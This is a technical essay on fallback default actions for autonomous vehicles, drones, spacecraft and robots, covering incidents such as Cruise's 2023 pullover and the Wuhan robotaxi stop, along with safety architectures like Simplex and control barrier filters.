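| Default action | What it assumes | Where it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops in its lane | Drivers behind notice it and can get past | Elevated roads, level crossings, routes for fire engines |
| Car pulls over | The roadside is free, and steering and side sensors work | When someone is beside or under the car |
| Drone returns home | It has a position fix, enough battery and a clear path | Near cranes, or when home is a moving boat |
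| Drone lands where it is | The ground below is flat, dry and empty | Over water, roads or crowds |
| Spacecraft enters safe mode | It can control its orientation and has time to wait | During a landing or a burn that it can't repeat |
| Robot arm holds still | Brakes or motors can support the load | When the arm has trapped someone's hand |

A drone's defaults also differ in how much information they need. A drone that loses its radio link needs a stored home position, a current position fix and a height that clears every obstacle on the way to fly home. Landing on the spot needs none of these, but it gives less control over where the flight ends. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, normally lands a multicopter when its position estimate fails.

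Hovering avoids both problems for as long as the battery lasts. If a drone has six minutes of charge left and its operator usually takes ten minutes to respond, hovering only delays the landing and uses up charge the drone needs to reach a better place to land.

### Doing nothing as a baseline

A moving machine has no neutral way to do nothing. For the delivery vehicle, doing nothing could mean sending no command and coasting towards the crossing, repeating the last command and continuing at 8 m/s, or holding its position, which it can do only after travelling another 12 m during the delay and braking.

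Researchers who study side effects have had to define inaction precisely. A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) reduce the agent's reward when its actions make states unreachable that would be reachable in a baseline. The agent's behaviour depends heavily on the designers' choice of baseline.

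If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent is also penalized for changes that people make. In one of the paper's examples, this gives it a reason to stop a person from eating sushi off a conveyor belt. The designers can instead use the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted, but this causes a problem when the agent's task is to take a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in that baseline, so the agent is penalized for leaving it intact and has a reason to put it back on the belt after collecting its reward.

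Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) uses a similar comparison but measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals.

The stepwise comparison works well for the vase but badly for a vehicle. If inaction means coasting, and coasting would hit a pedestrian, the baseline already includes the collision, so hitting the pedestrian adds no penalty. The comparison can also leave a bad default unpenalized. Once the delivery vehicle has stopped in the middle of a junction, doing nothing means staying there, so blocking the road adds no further penalty. Designers can replace "no command" with a policy they have checked for safety, such as braking to a halt in a clear place, but then they have to choose the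 default before they can measure side effects against it.

### The pullover in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked, but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

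Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent, the car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to get out of traffic after that kind of collision. If the software had located the impact correctly, the car would have stayed where it was.

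The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side from the impact until the final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but did not classify or track them. The pullover ended when a fault check found that the wheels were turning at different speeds. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and checked before driving on.

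With the costs from the running example, and an invented cost of 2 units for a pullover that goes well, the choice after the collision looks like this:

| Action | Nobody under the car | Person under the car |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 5 | 5 |
| Pull over | 2 | 1,000 |

If p is the probability that someone is under the car, pulling over has an expected loss of 2 + 998p, which is lower than 5 only if p is below 0.3%. Right after an impact at a crossing, the car would need very good evidence to justify a p that low, and a split-second classification from partly blocked sensors does not provide it. Pulling over was acceptable under the software's most probable hypothesis but disastrous under another that the data had not ruled out.

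The car had two defaults and used its ordinary perception system to choose between them. A default that needs little information loses much of that advantage if choosing it requires a lot.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to install software that would keep a car stationary after a collision like this one. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had shown regulators video of the crash without telling them about the dragging, and that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

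### Safe mode and the failed component

Spacecraft have one of the best-developed default actions. When onboard software detects a fault it can't resolve, it puts the craft into safe mode. It switches off instruments and other nonessential equipment, keeps the temperature within limits and, on a solar-powered craft, turns the panels towards the Sun. It also sets up a simple radio link and waits for commands from Earth. An otherwise healthy craft can often stay in safe mode for weeks, which gives engineers time to find the fault.

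New Horizons, NASA's probe to Pluto, entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its only flyby. Its main computer had become overloaded while compressing data and storing new commands at the same time. The probe switched to its backup computer, and controllers regained contact after 81 minutes. They returned it to its science schedule three days later. At that distance, a signal took about nine hours to travel to the probe and back.

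The same default would have been a poor choice during the flyby, even for an identical fault, because the probe would have passed Pluto while it waited for instructions. For those days, the team used a different mode, in which the software would recover from a fault and resume the planned observations.

Safe mode fails if it depends on a part that isn't working. SOHO, a solar observatory run by ESA and NASA, had an emergency routine that used thrusters to turn it back towards the Sun and a gyroscope called A to measure its roll. According to the agencies' joint investigation in 1998, controllers had switched A off to reduce wear, and an edited set of commands lacked the instruction to switch it on again in an emergency.

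In June 1998, the SOHO spacecraft entered its emergency routine. Gyroscope B showed that it was rolling, while gyroscope A, which was not spinning, showed almost no roll. The controllers noticed the disagreement, decided that B was faulty and turned it off. The thrusters then fired using A's readings. The roll increased until SOHO could no longer track the Sun and lost power and contact with Earth. The agencies took months to recover it.

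Vehicle designers can guard against this kind of dependence by listing the parts each default needs and removing a default from the options when one of those parts is suspect. A car with a blinded side camera shouldn't pull over towards that side. This depends on correctly identifying the faulty part, though, and in SOHO's case people removed the working one.

### The mass stop in Wuhan

At about 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports of driverless taxis stuck on the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. Early the next morning, the traffic police said that a preliminary investigation pointed to a system failure, that all the passengers had left the cars safely, and that no injuries had been reported (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). Videos on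 social media showed cars stopped on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing.

A traffic police officer gave the figure of at least 100 cars in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The officer said the doors could be opened, but that some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Local media reported some people were stuck for nearly two hours.

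The police statement did not explain the system failure. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese press article from 9 July, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. It also reports several rear-end collisions, but gives no source for either claim. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, says there were no accidents. Two weeks after the Chinese article, neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

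If the press account of the cause is right, each car's default worked as its designers intended. Stopping needed little information and did not need the cloud link that had failed. But the default was tolerable for one car and not for a hundred, some of which stopped on roads where passengers could not safely get out.

Designers who test cars one at a time can easily miss the risk that many will stop at once. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars on the road, and each car falls back once in 500 hours and stops for 15 minutes. On average, half a car is stopped at any moment. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more cars are stopped at a given moment is about one in six billion. But a fault in a service that all the cars share can stop the whole fleet in the same minute.

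A mass stop also makes help slower, because every car needs it at the same time. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) repeats a passenger's account of pressing the emergency button several times, being cut off each time, and calling customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. A default that is sustainable for ten minutes may not be for two hours, so designers who assume the shorter wait need to check whether help would still arrive that quickly if the whole fleet called at once.

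If a car loses its cloud link but its own sensors and computers still work, it can drive on slowly to a place where it will not block traffic, because losing the link gives it no new information about the road ahead. China's draft safety standard for automated vehicles takes this approach. The July article in 凤凰网 reports that the draft, completed on 16 June, requires a vehicle to use its onboard systems to handle unstable communications or a failure of remote assistance.

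#### The permit freeze

After Baidu's outage, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, so companies across the industry could not enlarge their fleets, begin new test projects or enter new cities. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* cites unnamed people who said three agencies met officials from the cities concerned in April and asked them to review their own operations. Baidu's service in Wuhan was already closed, while two rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, said their existing services were running normally.

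The national review ended in late June, and some cities had begun issuing permits again by 23 July. One of the first went to Momenta Global for trials in Shenzhen. In October, Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

It is less clear when Baidu's service in Wuhan resumed. The August report in 凤凰网 said people could hail its cars again in three districts. But in November, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) quoted local authorities as saying Apollo Go was running road tests in one of those districts to prepare for a phased return of commercial service. It also said that some areas had gradually resumed operations. A limited or trial service in August could account for both reports, but neither article says there was one.

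### The fallback ladder

Many systems have several fallbacks and an order for trying them. The robot controller that Zhong and colleagues tested in simulation in 2026 has a ladder with four steps, which it uses when its fixed safety check has rejected every candidate movement:

1. **Stop.** The robot carries out a braking manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance for every state in its operating range.
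2. **Recover.** It backs up along its recent path to the last state in which it had an acceptable movement.
3. **Replan.** It generates more candidates, over a shorter period and with more variety, and checks them again.
4. **Escalate.** It asks a person to take control and saves its observations for later analysis.

The controller tries the steps in order "until one succeeds". Under the paper's assumptions, the robot can always stop, so it would never reach the second step if a completed stop counted as success. The rule makes sense only if success means that the robot can continue its task.

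Stopping is a good first step for a robot on a factory floor, where standing still is usually harmless, but a car on an elevated road or a drone in the air needs a different one. A road vehicle should instead try its options in order, from the best outcome to the most dependable. It should drive to a safe place, pull over if it can't reach one, and stop in its lane if it can't pull over. This works only if the car can still stop at any point while trying the better options.

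Recovering before replanning is harder to justify. A stationary robot can replan without touching anything. To recover, it backs up through space that was clear a few seconds ago, assuming nobody has stepped into it since. The Cruise car did its worst damage when it moved again after stopping. Replanning first would take some computing time, and the robot would back up only if it found no new movement.

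Escalation may also come too late, because a person needs time to notice a request and understand the scene. The robot could instead send the request as soon as it stops and cancel it if replanning works. This would create extra work for the staff. During the San Francisco power cut, a surge of requests from Waymo's cars was part of the problem.

The experiments can't settle which order is better. Zhong and colleagues ran 600 simulated episodes of household manipulation tasks for each version of the controller. The full version used a fallback in 8% of episodes, had a collision in 3% and got stuck in 9%. They planned to report a separate rate for each step of the ladder, but their results combine the steps into one figure. People intervened in 12% of episodes and only 8% involved a fallback, so at least a third of the episodes with an intervention never used the ladder.

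The fallback rate still helps interpret the collision rate. With a simple geometric check, the controller fell back in 6% of episodes and collided in 11%. With the full safety check but no learned ranking of movements, it fell back in 11% and collided in 4%. Adding the learned ranking reduced fallbacks to 8% and collisions to 3%, though the change in collisions is small for a test of this size.

### Training a robot to hold still

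The ladder relies on separate, fixed code to stop the robot. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, and it contains no such code. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers train such a model not to perform a particular task.

Researchers let the original model start the forbidden task and then handed control to the retrained one. Some retrained models did not switch on a stove when they had control from the start, but did so in nearly every run when they took over partway through. Others left the forbidden task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding. A test that counted only completed tasks would have recorded the drop as a success.

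Their method, SAFI, teaches the model a specific default. The researchers replace the movements at every stage of recorded demonstrations of the forbidden task with an instruction to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. They then train the model on these altered recordings and unaltered recordings of permitted tasks, giving both sets equal weight.

The command for "no movement" can differ between joint directions because the model's outputs are scaled to each direction's usual range. If movements in one direction normally run from −0.2 to 0.6, an output of −1 stands for −0.2 and an output of 1 stands for 0.6. An output of −0.5 then means no movement, and an output of zero would move the arm by 0.2. SAFI calculates the no-movement value for each direction.

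Liu and colleagues tested the method in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The new model took over either shortly after the gripper closed or halfway between then and the end of the task. In the table, an "incident" is a harmful physical event, such as a dropped object.

| Model | Completed the forbidden task | Physical incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Gradient ascent, which trains against the recorded movements | 12.2% | 16.3% |
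| Refusal training, which teaches the arm to return to its home position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Gradient ascent made the model worse at the forbidden task without teaching it what to do instead, and in every run the model sent commands at the limits of what the controller accepts. With SAFI, objects moved 3.1 cm on average after the takeover in two of the three groups of tasks, compared with 27.6 cm with refusal training. The model still completed 96.9% and 93.1% of permitted tasks in those groups, down from 99.2% and 94.2%. Leaving the permitted tasks out of the training reduced that success rate to zero, because the robot learned to hold still whatever the instruction was, much like the agents in the previous section that ended up always falling back.

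The incident count was zero partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. Before training, they ran a script that held the arm still, then kept only the tasks in which this prevented both completion and incidents. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to hold still when that is safe, but not how often it is safe. Liu and colleagues note that an unstable object or an arm already in contact with something may call for a controlled movement, such as putting the object down. They tested only one family of models, with one training run for each setting and no physical robot.

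SAFI also does not specify when to fall back. The model holds still because developers have forbidden a task in advance, regardless of how uncertain it is. A robot with incomplete data would still need a monitor or a decision rule to trigger the hold.

### Generating a default for the scene

A fixed default action can be wrong in a scene its designers never imagined. FORTRESS, the system in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, starts from a general strategy, such as landing on an empty flat roof, and works out where and how to carry it out in the current scene. It does the slow part of this work before anything goes wrong.

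During normal flight, a vision model looks for suitable roofs, and the system stores their positions. A language model lists possible dangers in the surroundings, such as "near human" or "high temperature". The system converts these phrases and descriptions of past safe scenes into vectors. It then sets a threshold for each danger that flags only a small, chosen share of the safe scenes. The system can then treat a ladder as harmless and a person on a ladder as a hazard, even if it has no record of an accident with either.

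When a monitor raises an alarm, the system loads the stored landing sites and searches for a path that minimizes the worst danger along the way. If it finds no safe path to one site, it tries another. It also records which danger ruled out each option, which helps engineers see why it couldn't reach any site safely.

The researchers tested how well the thresholds separated safe scenes from dangerous ones. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of dangerous scenes and the share of safe scenes that a method classifies correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. The boat and road scenes were synthetic, and the third set came from a four-legged robot in a room under construction.

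| Method | Boat | Road vehicle | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI's vectors | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI's vectors | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2's vectors | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Asking the reasoning model o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

FORTRESS had the highest score in every column, but with a different source of vectors each time. An engineer who chose Voyage AI's vectors for their result on the boat would have scored 0.73 on the walking robot, well below o3-mini. The paper's claim that FORTRESS is more accurate than a reasoning model holds only if the engineer can tell in advance which vectors suit the scene. Speed is the more dependable advantage, since the danger check took about 0.01 seconds on the drone's computer.

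In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced safe landing plans more often than two methods adapted from earlier work. One of these was based on AESOP, which chooses among fallback plans prepared in advance. The researchers also tested FORTRESS on a real drone. Motion-capture cameras supplied the drone's position, so the test did not include the errors of satellite navigation.

On that drone, finding possible landing places took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the language model. If the delivery vehicle used the same system, it would travel 47 m while the image model was finding places to stop, so even the newest place on the list could already be behind the vehicle. The list of dangers could also be out of date, because a roof that was empty when the drone stored its position may have people on it by the time the drone needs to land. The final check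 therefore has to use current sensor data.

Planning the path after an alarm took another 1.3 seconds on average. The delivery vehicle would cover about 10 m in that time, so waiting for the plan before braking would increase its stopping distance from 12 m to 22 m. It would have to brake first and follow the plan once it was ready. Hodge and colleagues warn that safety guarantees can't be assumed to hold once a system leaves its operating domain. The models that generate the plan may then be as unreliable as the models the plan is meant to replace, so even a system that generates its own fallbacks needs a simple one that doesn't depend on any of these models.

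## Keeping the default action available

A default action protects a vehicle only while the vehicle can still carry it out. At 8 m/s, the delivery vehicle travels 4 m before its brakes take effect and another 8 m while braking to a stop. If someone appears 10 m ahead, it can't stop in time, though it could have a moment earlier. The controller must therefore take a step only if it predicts that the default action will still work afterward.

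### How the view limits the speed

At a speed of v metres per second, the vehicle needs 0.5v + v²/8 metres to stop. The first term is the distance it covers during the half-second delay, and the second is its braking distance at 4 m/s². The total must not exceed the distance the vehicle can see is clear. If the van leaves only 6 m in view, the vehicle's top speed is about 5.2 m/s.

| What the vehicle allows for | Top speed with 6 m in view |
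|---|---|
| A stationary obstacle and an exact sensor | 5.2 m/s |
| A stationary obstacle and 1.5 m of sensor error | 4.3 m/s |
| The same sensor error and a person walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s | 3.0 m/s |

The 1.5 m margin is three standard deviations of the range sensor's error. The last row matters because the person keeps moving while the vehicle brakes. Stopping from 4.3 m/s takes about 1.6 seconds, and a person can walk 2.4 m in that time.

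A vehicle that keeps to the limit can stop whether or not anyone is behind the van, so these calculations don't need the 2% chance that someone is there. The drawback is that the vehicle slows down at every van that blocks its view, including the 98% with nobody behind them.

### The Simplex architecture

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described how to apply this condition to a controller too complicated to verify. In his Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally controls the system. A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to prove that it works, carries out the default action. A switch predicts the state after the next command and gives control to the backup before the system leaves the safe set, the states from which the backup can prevent harm.

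The safe set excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. At 8 m/s and 10 m from the crossing, the delivery vehicle has hit nobody, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer stop before the crossing. If the system switched to the default action only once an emergency was visible, it would switch too late.

The proof covers only the backup and the switch, so it doesn't depend on what the high-performance controller does, which makes the architecture attractive for learned controllers. Its main drawback is unnecessary switching. Engineers can rarely calculate the exact safe set of a real machine, so they prove a smaller set safe, and the backup takes over in many states that were safe. If the delivery vehicle's engineers had to assume wet roads at all times, the vehicle would brake early on dry ones too.

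Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this loss for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. They calculate a safe set in advance for each range of path curvature. While the robot drives, the switch uses only the sets for ranges that the path ahead may contain, so the limits for sharp bends don't restrict the robot on gentle ones. Verifying one backup took about 100 minutes on a laptop, but the check on the robot took 0.03 milliseconds on average and at most 4.1 milliseconds, in a 50-millisecond control cycle.

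The robot also had two backups. The slower one could recover from more states, and the faster one returned to the path sooner. Using both gave a modest gain. In simulation, the robot was 0.44 m off its path on average when the switch intervened, compared with 0.41 m with only the slower backup and 0.39 m with only the faster one.

### Correcting a command

A Simplex switch replaces the whole controller, even when slightly gentler acceleration would have been enough. A safety filter instead changes the planner's command as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter accepts a command only if

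dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the designers choose. The safety margin h may shrink at a rate of at most α times its current value. If α is 1 per second, an 8 m margin may shrink at up to 8 m/s and a 4 m margin at up to 4 m/s, while a margin of zero may not shrink at all. Even if the planner always lets the margin shrink at the maximum rate, the shrinking slows as the margin gets smaller, so the margin never reaches zero.

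For the delivery vehicle, h can be d − v²/8, the distance to the crossing minus the braking distance. A command takes half a second to act, so the filter uses the d and v it predicts for that moment. With acceleration a, the distance to the crossing falls at a rate of v and the braking distance changes at a rate of va/4, so the condition becomes a ≤ 4(αh/v − 1). The table gives the result at 8 m/s, with α = 1.

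| Distance when the command acts | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 12 m | 2 m/s² |
| 16 m | 8 m | 0 |
| 12 m | 4 m | −2 m/s² |
| 8 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

If the planner commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 12 m, the filter makes the vehicle brake at 2 m/s² instead. If the planner commands braking at 3 m/s², the filter does not change the command. A larger α postpones the braking. With α = 2, the vehicle could still hold its speed at 12 m, but it would have to brake harder later.

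Finding a suitable h is the difficult part. If the designers used the distance d alone, with α = 1, the condition would let the vehicle drive at 8 m/s when it was 8 m away. To keep obeying the condition from there, it would have to slow down at 8 m/s², twice what its brakes can manage, and the filter would soon have no acceptable command to issue. Jäger and colleagues list the difficulty of finding h among the main weaknesses of barrier filters, along with the work of solving an optimization problem in every control cycle. That problem is easy to solve when the machine's motion depends linearly on the command, but otherwise solving it can take an unpredictable amount of time.

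### Simulating the backup

A controller can avoid working out the safe set in advance by testing the default action as it drives:

1. It takes the planner's proposed command and predicts the state one control cycle later.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup controller until the vehicle has come to rest.
3. It checks that the simulated vehicle stays in space it knows to be clear, and that it stops somewhere it can remain.
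4. If the simulation passes, the controller carries out the command and saves the simulated stop.
5. If the simulation fails, the controller carries out the stop it saved in the previous cycle.

Suppose the delivery vehicle is travelling at 8 m/s with 12.5 m of clear road, needs 12 m to stop, and runs this test every 0.05 seconds. One more cycle would leave 12.1 m, which is enough to stop, so it continues. The next would leave only 11.7 m, so it begins the saved stop and comes to rest with 0.1 m to spare. If the vehicle starts in a state from which it can stop, and its model and map stay correct, it always has either a new stop that passed the test or the previous one.

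The simulation has to run to the end of the manoeuvre. A one-second simulation from 9 m away would find no collision, because the vehicle covers only 7.5 m in that second. But the vehicle would still be moving at 6 m/s with 1.5 m left.

### Testing several backups at once

A single backup manoeuvre fails whenever the scene rules it out, even if another would have worked. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that tests a library of manoeuvres in parallel, such as stopping, changing lanes or entering a side room. At each update, the filter simulates every manoeuvre for a few seconds and discards those that would break a safety limit. For each of the rest, it uses the barrier condition to find the commands that would keep that manoeuvre available. It selects the manoeuvre that leaves the widest choice of commands, then applies whichever of those commands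 is closest to the planner's command. The robot normally continues towards its goal without performing the selected manoeuvre.

The hardest test simulated a hospital robot with a top speed of 2.85 m/s. Stretchers moving at 3 m/s filled the width of its corridor, so it could neither pass nor outrun them, and stopping would leave it in their path. It could avoid a collision only by waiting in a side room until they had passed. Another test put obstacles on a patch of black ice, where a vehicle might have to swerve because it couldn't brake in time. The other two tests involved drones among moving obstacles. The table gives the share of 100 trials that failed in each test.

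| Filter | Hospital robot | Vehicle on ice | Drone in warehouse | Drone among 48 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library, widest choice of commands | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Library, smallest change to the command | 99% | 34% | 82% | 16% |
| Earlier filter with several backups | 100% | 0% | 85% | 84% |
| Best filter with one backup | 86% | 14% | 68% | 1% |

The first two rows use the same manoeuvres and differ only in how the filter chooses among them. In the hospital, choosing the smallest change tended to keep the robot driving on until it no longer had time to reach a room before the stretchers arrived. Choosing the manoeuvre that leaves the most commands available made the robot respond earlier. The comparison with single-backup filters is less informative for the hospital, because those filters could only retreat along the robot's route, not enter a room. In the last column, one backup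 did almost as well as the library. Even no failures in 100 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

Kim and colleagues also prove when a library is large enough. Suppose some manoeuvre would clear every obstacle by 0.5 m. If the library contains a manoeuvre that stays within 0.4 m of that one, the library's manoeuvre clears every obstacle by at least 0.1 m. Tighter spaces therefore need larger libraries. In the warehouse, when the number of escape directions rose from four to 64, failures fell from 8% to zero and the average computing time rose from 13 to 23 milliseconds.

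The filter doesn't require every manoeuvre to end in a state that the robot can hold, because such states are hard to identify when the surroundings keep changing. A manoeuvre that passes the simulation is therefore not guaranteed to be safe after the simulated period ends. For example, a hospital robot retreating at full speed, 2 m ahead of a stretcher, would lose about 1.1 m of its lead in the 7.2 seconds that the filter simulates. The retreat would pass, but the stretcher would catch the robot about six seconds after the simulated period ended. If every manoeuvre fails the test, the filter applies the one with the best predicted margin, without guaranteeing safety. Kim and colleagues prove lasting safety for a stricter library, in which every manoeuvre is a verified backup and neither the robot's dynamics nor its constraints change.

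### A verified check on perception

All these checks depend on the controller's map of obstacles. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) applies the Simplex idea to the perception that produces the map. A neural network drives the car, while a conventional lidar program looks for obstacles that the network has missed and brakes if one is in the way.

Engineers can work out which obstacles the lidar program is certain to detect. To be sure of detection, an obstacle at distance x must be at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of 0.02 for k and 0.1 m for b, the program would be certain to detect an object 0.3 m high only within 10 m. If objects of that height mattered, this range would limit the delivery vehicle's speed to 7.2 m/s.

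Perception Simplex, an earlier version of Synergistic Simplex, often stopped for harmless objects because it couldn't determine which lane they were in. Synergistic Simplex gives the lidar program the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The system still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane.

Safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on a neural network's unverified output. Bansal and colleagues argue that an exception for lane detection is acceptable because lane detection and obstacle detection don't use each other's results. If lane detection fails, the car may drift into oncoming traffic whatever the lidar program does, so the original guarantee never covered that fault. They rule out sharing any step that feeds the network's obstacle detector, since one fault there could disable both detectors.

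The exception adds risk when lane and obstacle detection fail together. If each fault has a 50% chance of passing to the next component, the chance of a system failure is 75% with the network alone, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex. How much this matters depends on how often both fail at once. The two functions use the same sensor data, so glare could impair both even though neither uses the other's output.

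In the main experiment, the researchers made the network ignore a parked obstacle in a driving simulator. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs with the network alone, while both safety systems stopped it every time. When the obstacle was close by in the next lane, the car never crashed. It completed the route in one run out of ten with Perception Simplex and in seven with Synergistic Simplex.

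The architecture can also send the detected obstacle to the planner and let it find a new route before the brakes intervene. In a different simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way. It succeeded when the planner began changing lanes early enough. No single system in the study used both links.

### Where the guarantees break

The proofs apply to a model, and the real machine can behave differently. Black ice with a friction coefficient of 0.25 limits braking to about 2.5 m/s², which increases the delivery vehicle's stopping distance at 8 m/s from 12 m to 17 m. If the vehicle relied on the dry-road figure and began its stop 12 m from the crossing, it would still be moving at about 5 m/s when it got there. Kim and colleagues' filter received the correct friction value as soon as the vehicle reached the ice, so their test doesn't show how the filter performs when a sudden change in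 friction goes undetected.

Jäger and colleagues measured what happens when the model is wrong. They reversed the robot's steering commands to imitate a fault and let the switch intervene. In an ideal simulation, predicting one control cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 m of its path in all 1,000 runs per configuration. The real robot was subject to effects that the model left out, such as wheel slip and motor delays.

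| How far ahead the switch predicted | Largest distance from the path, real robot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.7 m |

Predicting further ahead made the switch act sooner, which compensated for the missing effects. But the researchers found a suitable prediction time by trial and error, so the proof no longer accounts for the result. At 0.5 seconds, each backup kept the robot within the 1 m limit when used alone. The robot was less safe with both available, and broke the limit three times when it switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery.

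A wrong state estimate does similar damage. If the range sensor's standard deviation is 0.5 m, about one reading in 740 overstates the distance by more than the 1.5 m margin. If rain doubles the standard deviation, about one in 15 does. The 2 m error from a quarter-second-old reading exceeds the margin even in dry weather. The controller's test would pass in each case because it would use the same wrong distance.

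The guarantees also don't cover someone who is missing from the map. Kim and colleagues assume that the space their filter treats as clear really is clear. Bansal and colleagues assume that the sensors work and that obstacles don't move towards the car, which excludes a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. A simulated backup would probably not have prevented the Cruise car from dragging the woman beneath it in 2023, because the software wasn't tracking her and the simulated pullover would have looked clear.

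A controller can also switch too quickly between the planner and the default action. Suppose the delivery vehicle reaches the edge of its safe set and brakes. A moment later it is just inside the set again, so the planner takes over and accelerates, and the cycle repeats. This chattering wears out the brakes and gives passengers a rough ride. It can also be unsafe if each new command arrives before the previous one has taken effect.

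The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means the condition for returning control is stricter than the condition for taking it away. The vehicle could start braking at the edge of the safe set but wait until it was several metres inside before letting the planner resume. Jäger and colleagues also let the system switch backups during a recovery only if the new backup has a shorter maximum recovery time, which limits the number of switches. The exact hysteresis setting made no consistent difference in their simulations, perhaps because the robot's safe set extended well beyond the region where it handed control back.

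### The freezing robot problem

A vehicle that never moves passes all of these safety tests. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described a related difficulty in 2010 that they called the freezing robot problem. The further ahead a robot in a crowd predicts people's movements, the larger the area where each person might be. Eventually these areas cover every path, so the robot stays where it is or makes needless detours.

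Suppose two people stand 6 m apart, and the robot surrounds each with a circle whose radius grows by 1 m for every second it predicts ahead. The circles meet after three seconds. If the robot needs four seconds to reach the gap, it finds no safe path between the two people. Waiting doesn't help, because the circles in the next prediction will grow in the same way.

One reply is that the robot doesn't need a safe path all the way to its goal. It will have new readings by the time it reaches the gap, so for now it only has to be able to stop after its next step. Some researchers use an even weaker condition, called passive safety, which requires the robot to be stationary before any contact. At 0.5 m/s, the delivery vehicle would stop in about 0.3 m and 0.6 seconds. A person walking towards it would cover 0.9 m in that time, so 1.2 m of clear space would be enough. Passive safety suits a slow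 machine among pedestrians, but a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind.

Even short steps can leave a robot stuck in a dense crowd. Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of each person wouldn't solve this, because people get through crowds by making room for one another. If a robot predicts that everyone will keep walking as though it weren't there, it may find no gap. Their method predicts the robot's and people's movements together and gives little weight to combinations in which they collide. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2015), Trautman and colleagues tested the method over 488 runs in a university cafeteria. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version of their method.

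A robot that relies on people making room for it still needs a stop that works when they don't, since somebody may be looking at a phone or may not have seen the robot. If that stop has to allow for every movement a person could make, the robot may freeze again, though passive safety reduces the space the robot needs.

### A guarantee of reaching the goal

Designers can instead choose a fallback that makes progress. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a learned controller with a slower one that already reaches the goal reliably. The wrapper uses the critic, a network from the learned controller's training that scores how promising each state is, and needs no model of the machine.

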